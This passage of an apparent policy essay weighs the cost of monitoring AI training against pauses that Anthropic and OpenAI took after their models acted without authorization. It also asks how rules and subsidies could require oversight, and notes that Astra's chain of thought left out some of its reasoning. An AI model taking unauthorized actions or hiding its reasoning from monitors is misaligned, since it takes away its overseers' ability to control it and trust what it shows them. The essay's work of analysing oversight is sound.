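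At the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training, after Claude models took unauthorized actions, so the gap between the companies was smaller than it had looked. Anthropic told Axios that the pauses gave it time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolated environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, Axios, 2026). It had already decided to pay for the monitoring, so the obstacle at that point was the time its engineers needed.

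Competition may still have influenced what the companies were willing to promise. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic once agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but softened that commitment in February. A company can stop briefly after an incident without committing to stop in future, when a rival might be ahead.

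The pauses also show that leaving out monitoring can set training back more than running it would. By the earlier estimate, monitoring at 20% of inference adds about 5% to the compute for reinforcement learning. A two-week pause loses as much training as that overhead would over 40 weeks. The comparison is rough because OpenAI also used the pause to improve its security, and monitoring alone might not have prevented the pause.

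### What would help in each case

If a developer can afford a method but won't pay for it, a subsidy or a legal requirement can change the decision. A requirement would work better if it specified what the monitoring has to achieve. If companies had to use 20% of their inference compute for oversight, Anthropic would get no credit for reducing the compute its classifiers need. It would benefit from that reduction under a rule on coverage and recall, although regulators would need test cases that the developers hadn't seen.

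The rule also has to cover internal evaluations. Küsters argues that the Hugging Face incident probably falls outside the reporting requirements of the EU's AI Act, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a product reaches the market. If companies have to monitor only the models they sell, they still face competitive pressure to save compute on internal evaluations.

Engineering helps when a method works but needs too much compute. Probes and cascades have already reduced the compute needed for some monitoring enough to allow full coverage, and a similar improvement could make it practical to generate written descriptions of activations for larger samples. A subsidy is less useful here, since no realistic one could pay for descriptions of every token.

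None of these measures would make an ineffective method work. Paying developers to run today's sparse autoencoders on all traffic would mostly give them a less accurate substitute for probes, and a law requiring them to read Astra's chain of thought wouldn't reveal the reasoning missing from it. Regulators could require models to remain monitorable, but developers would first need to know how to train capable models that way. OpenAI says Astra's results show the need for ways to audit a model's alignment without relying on its chain of thought, which only research can provide.
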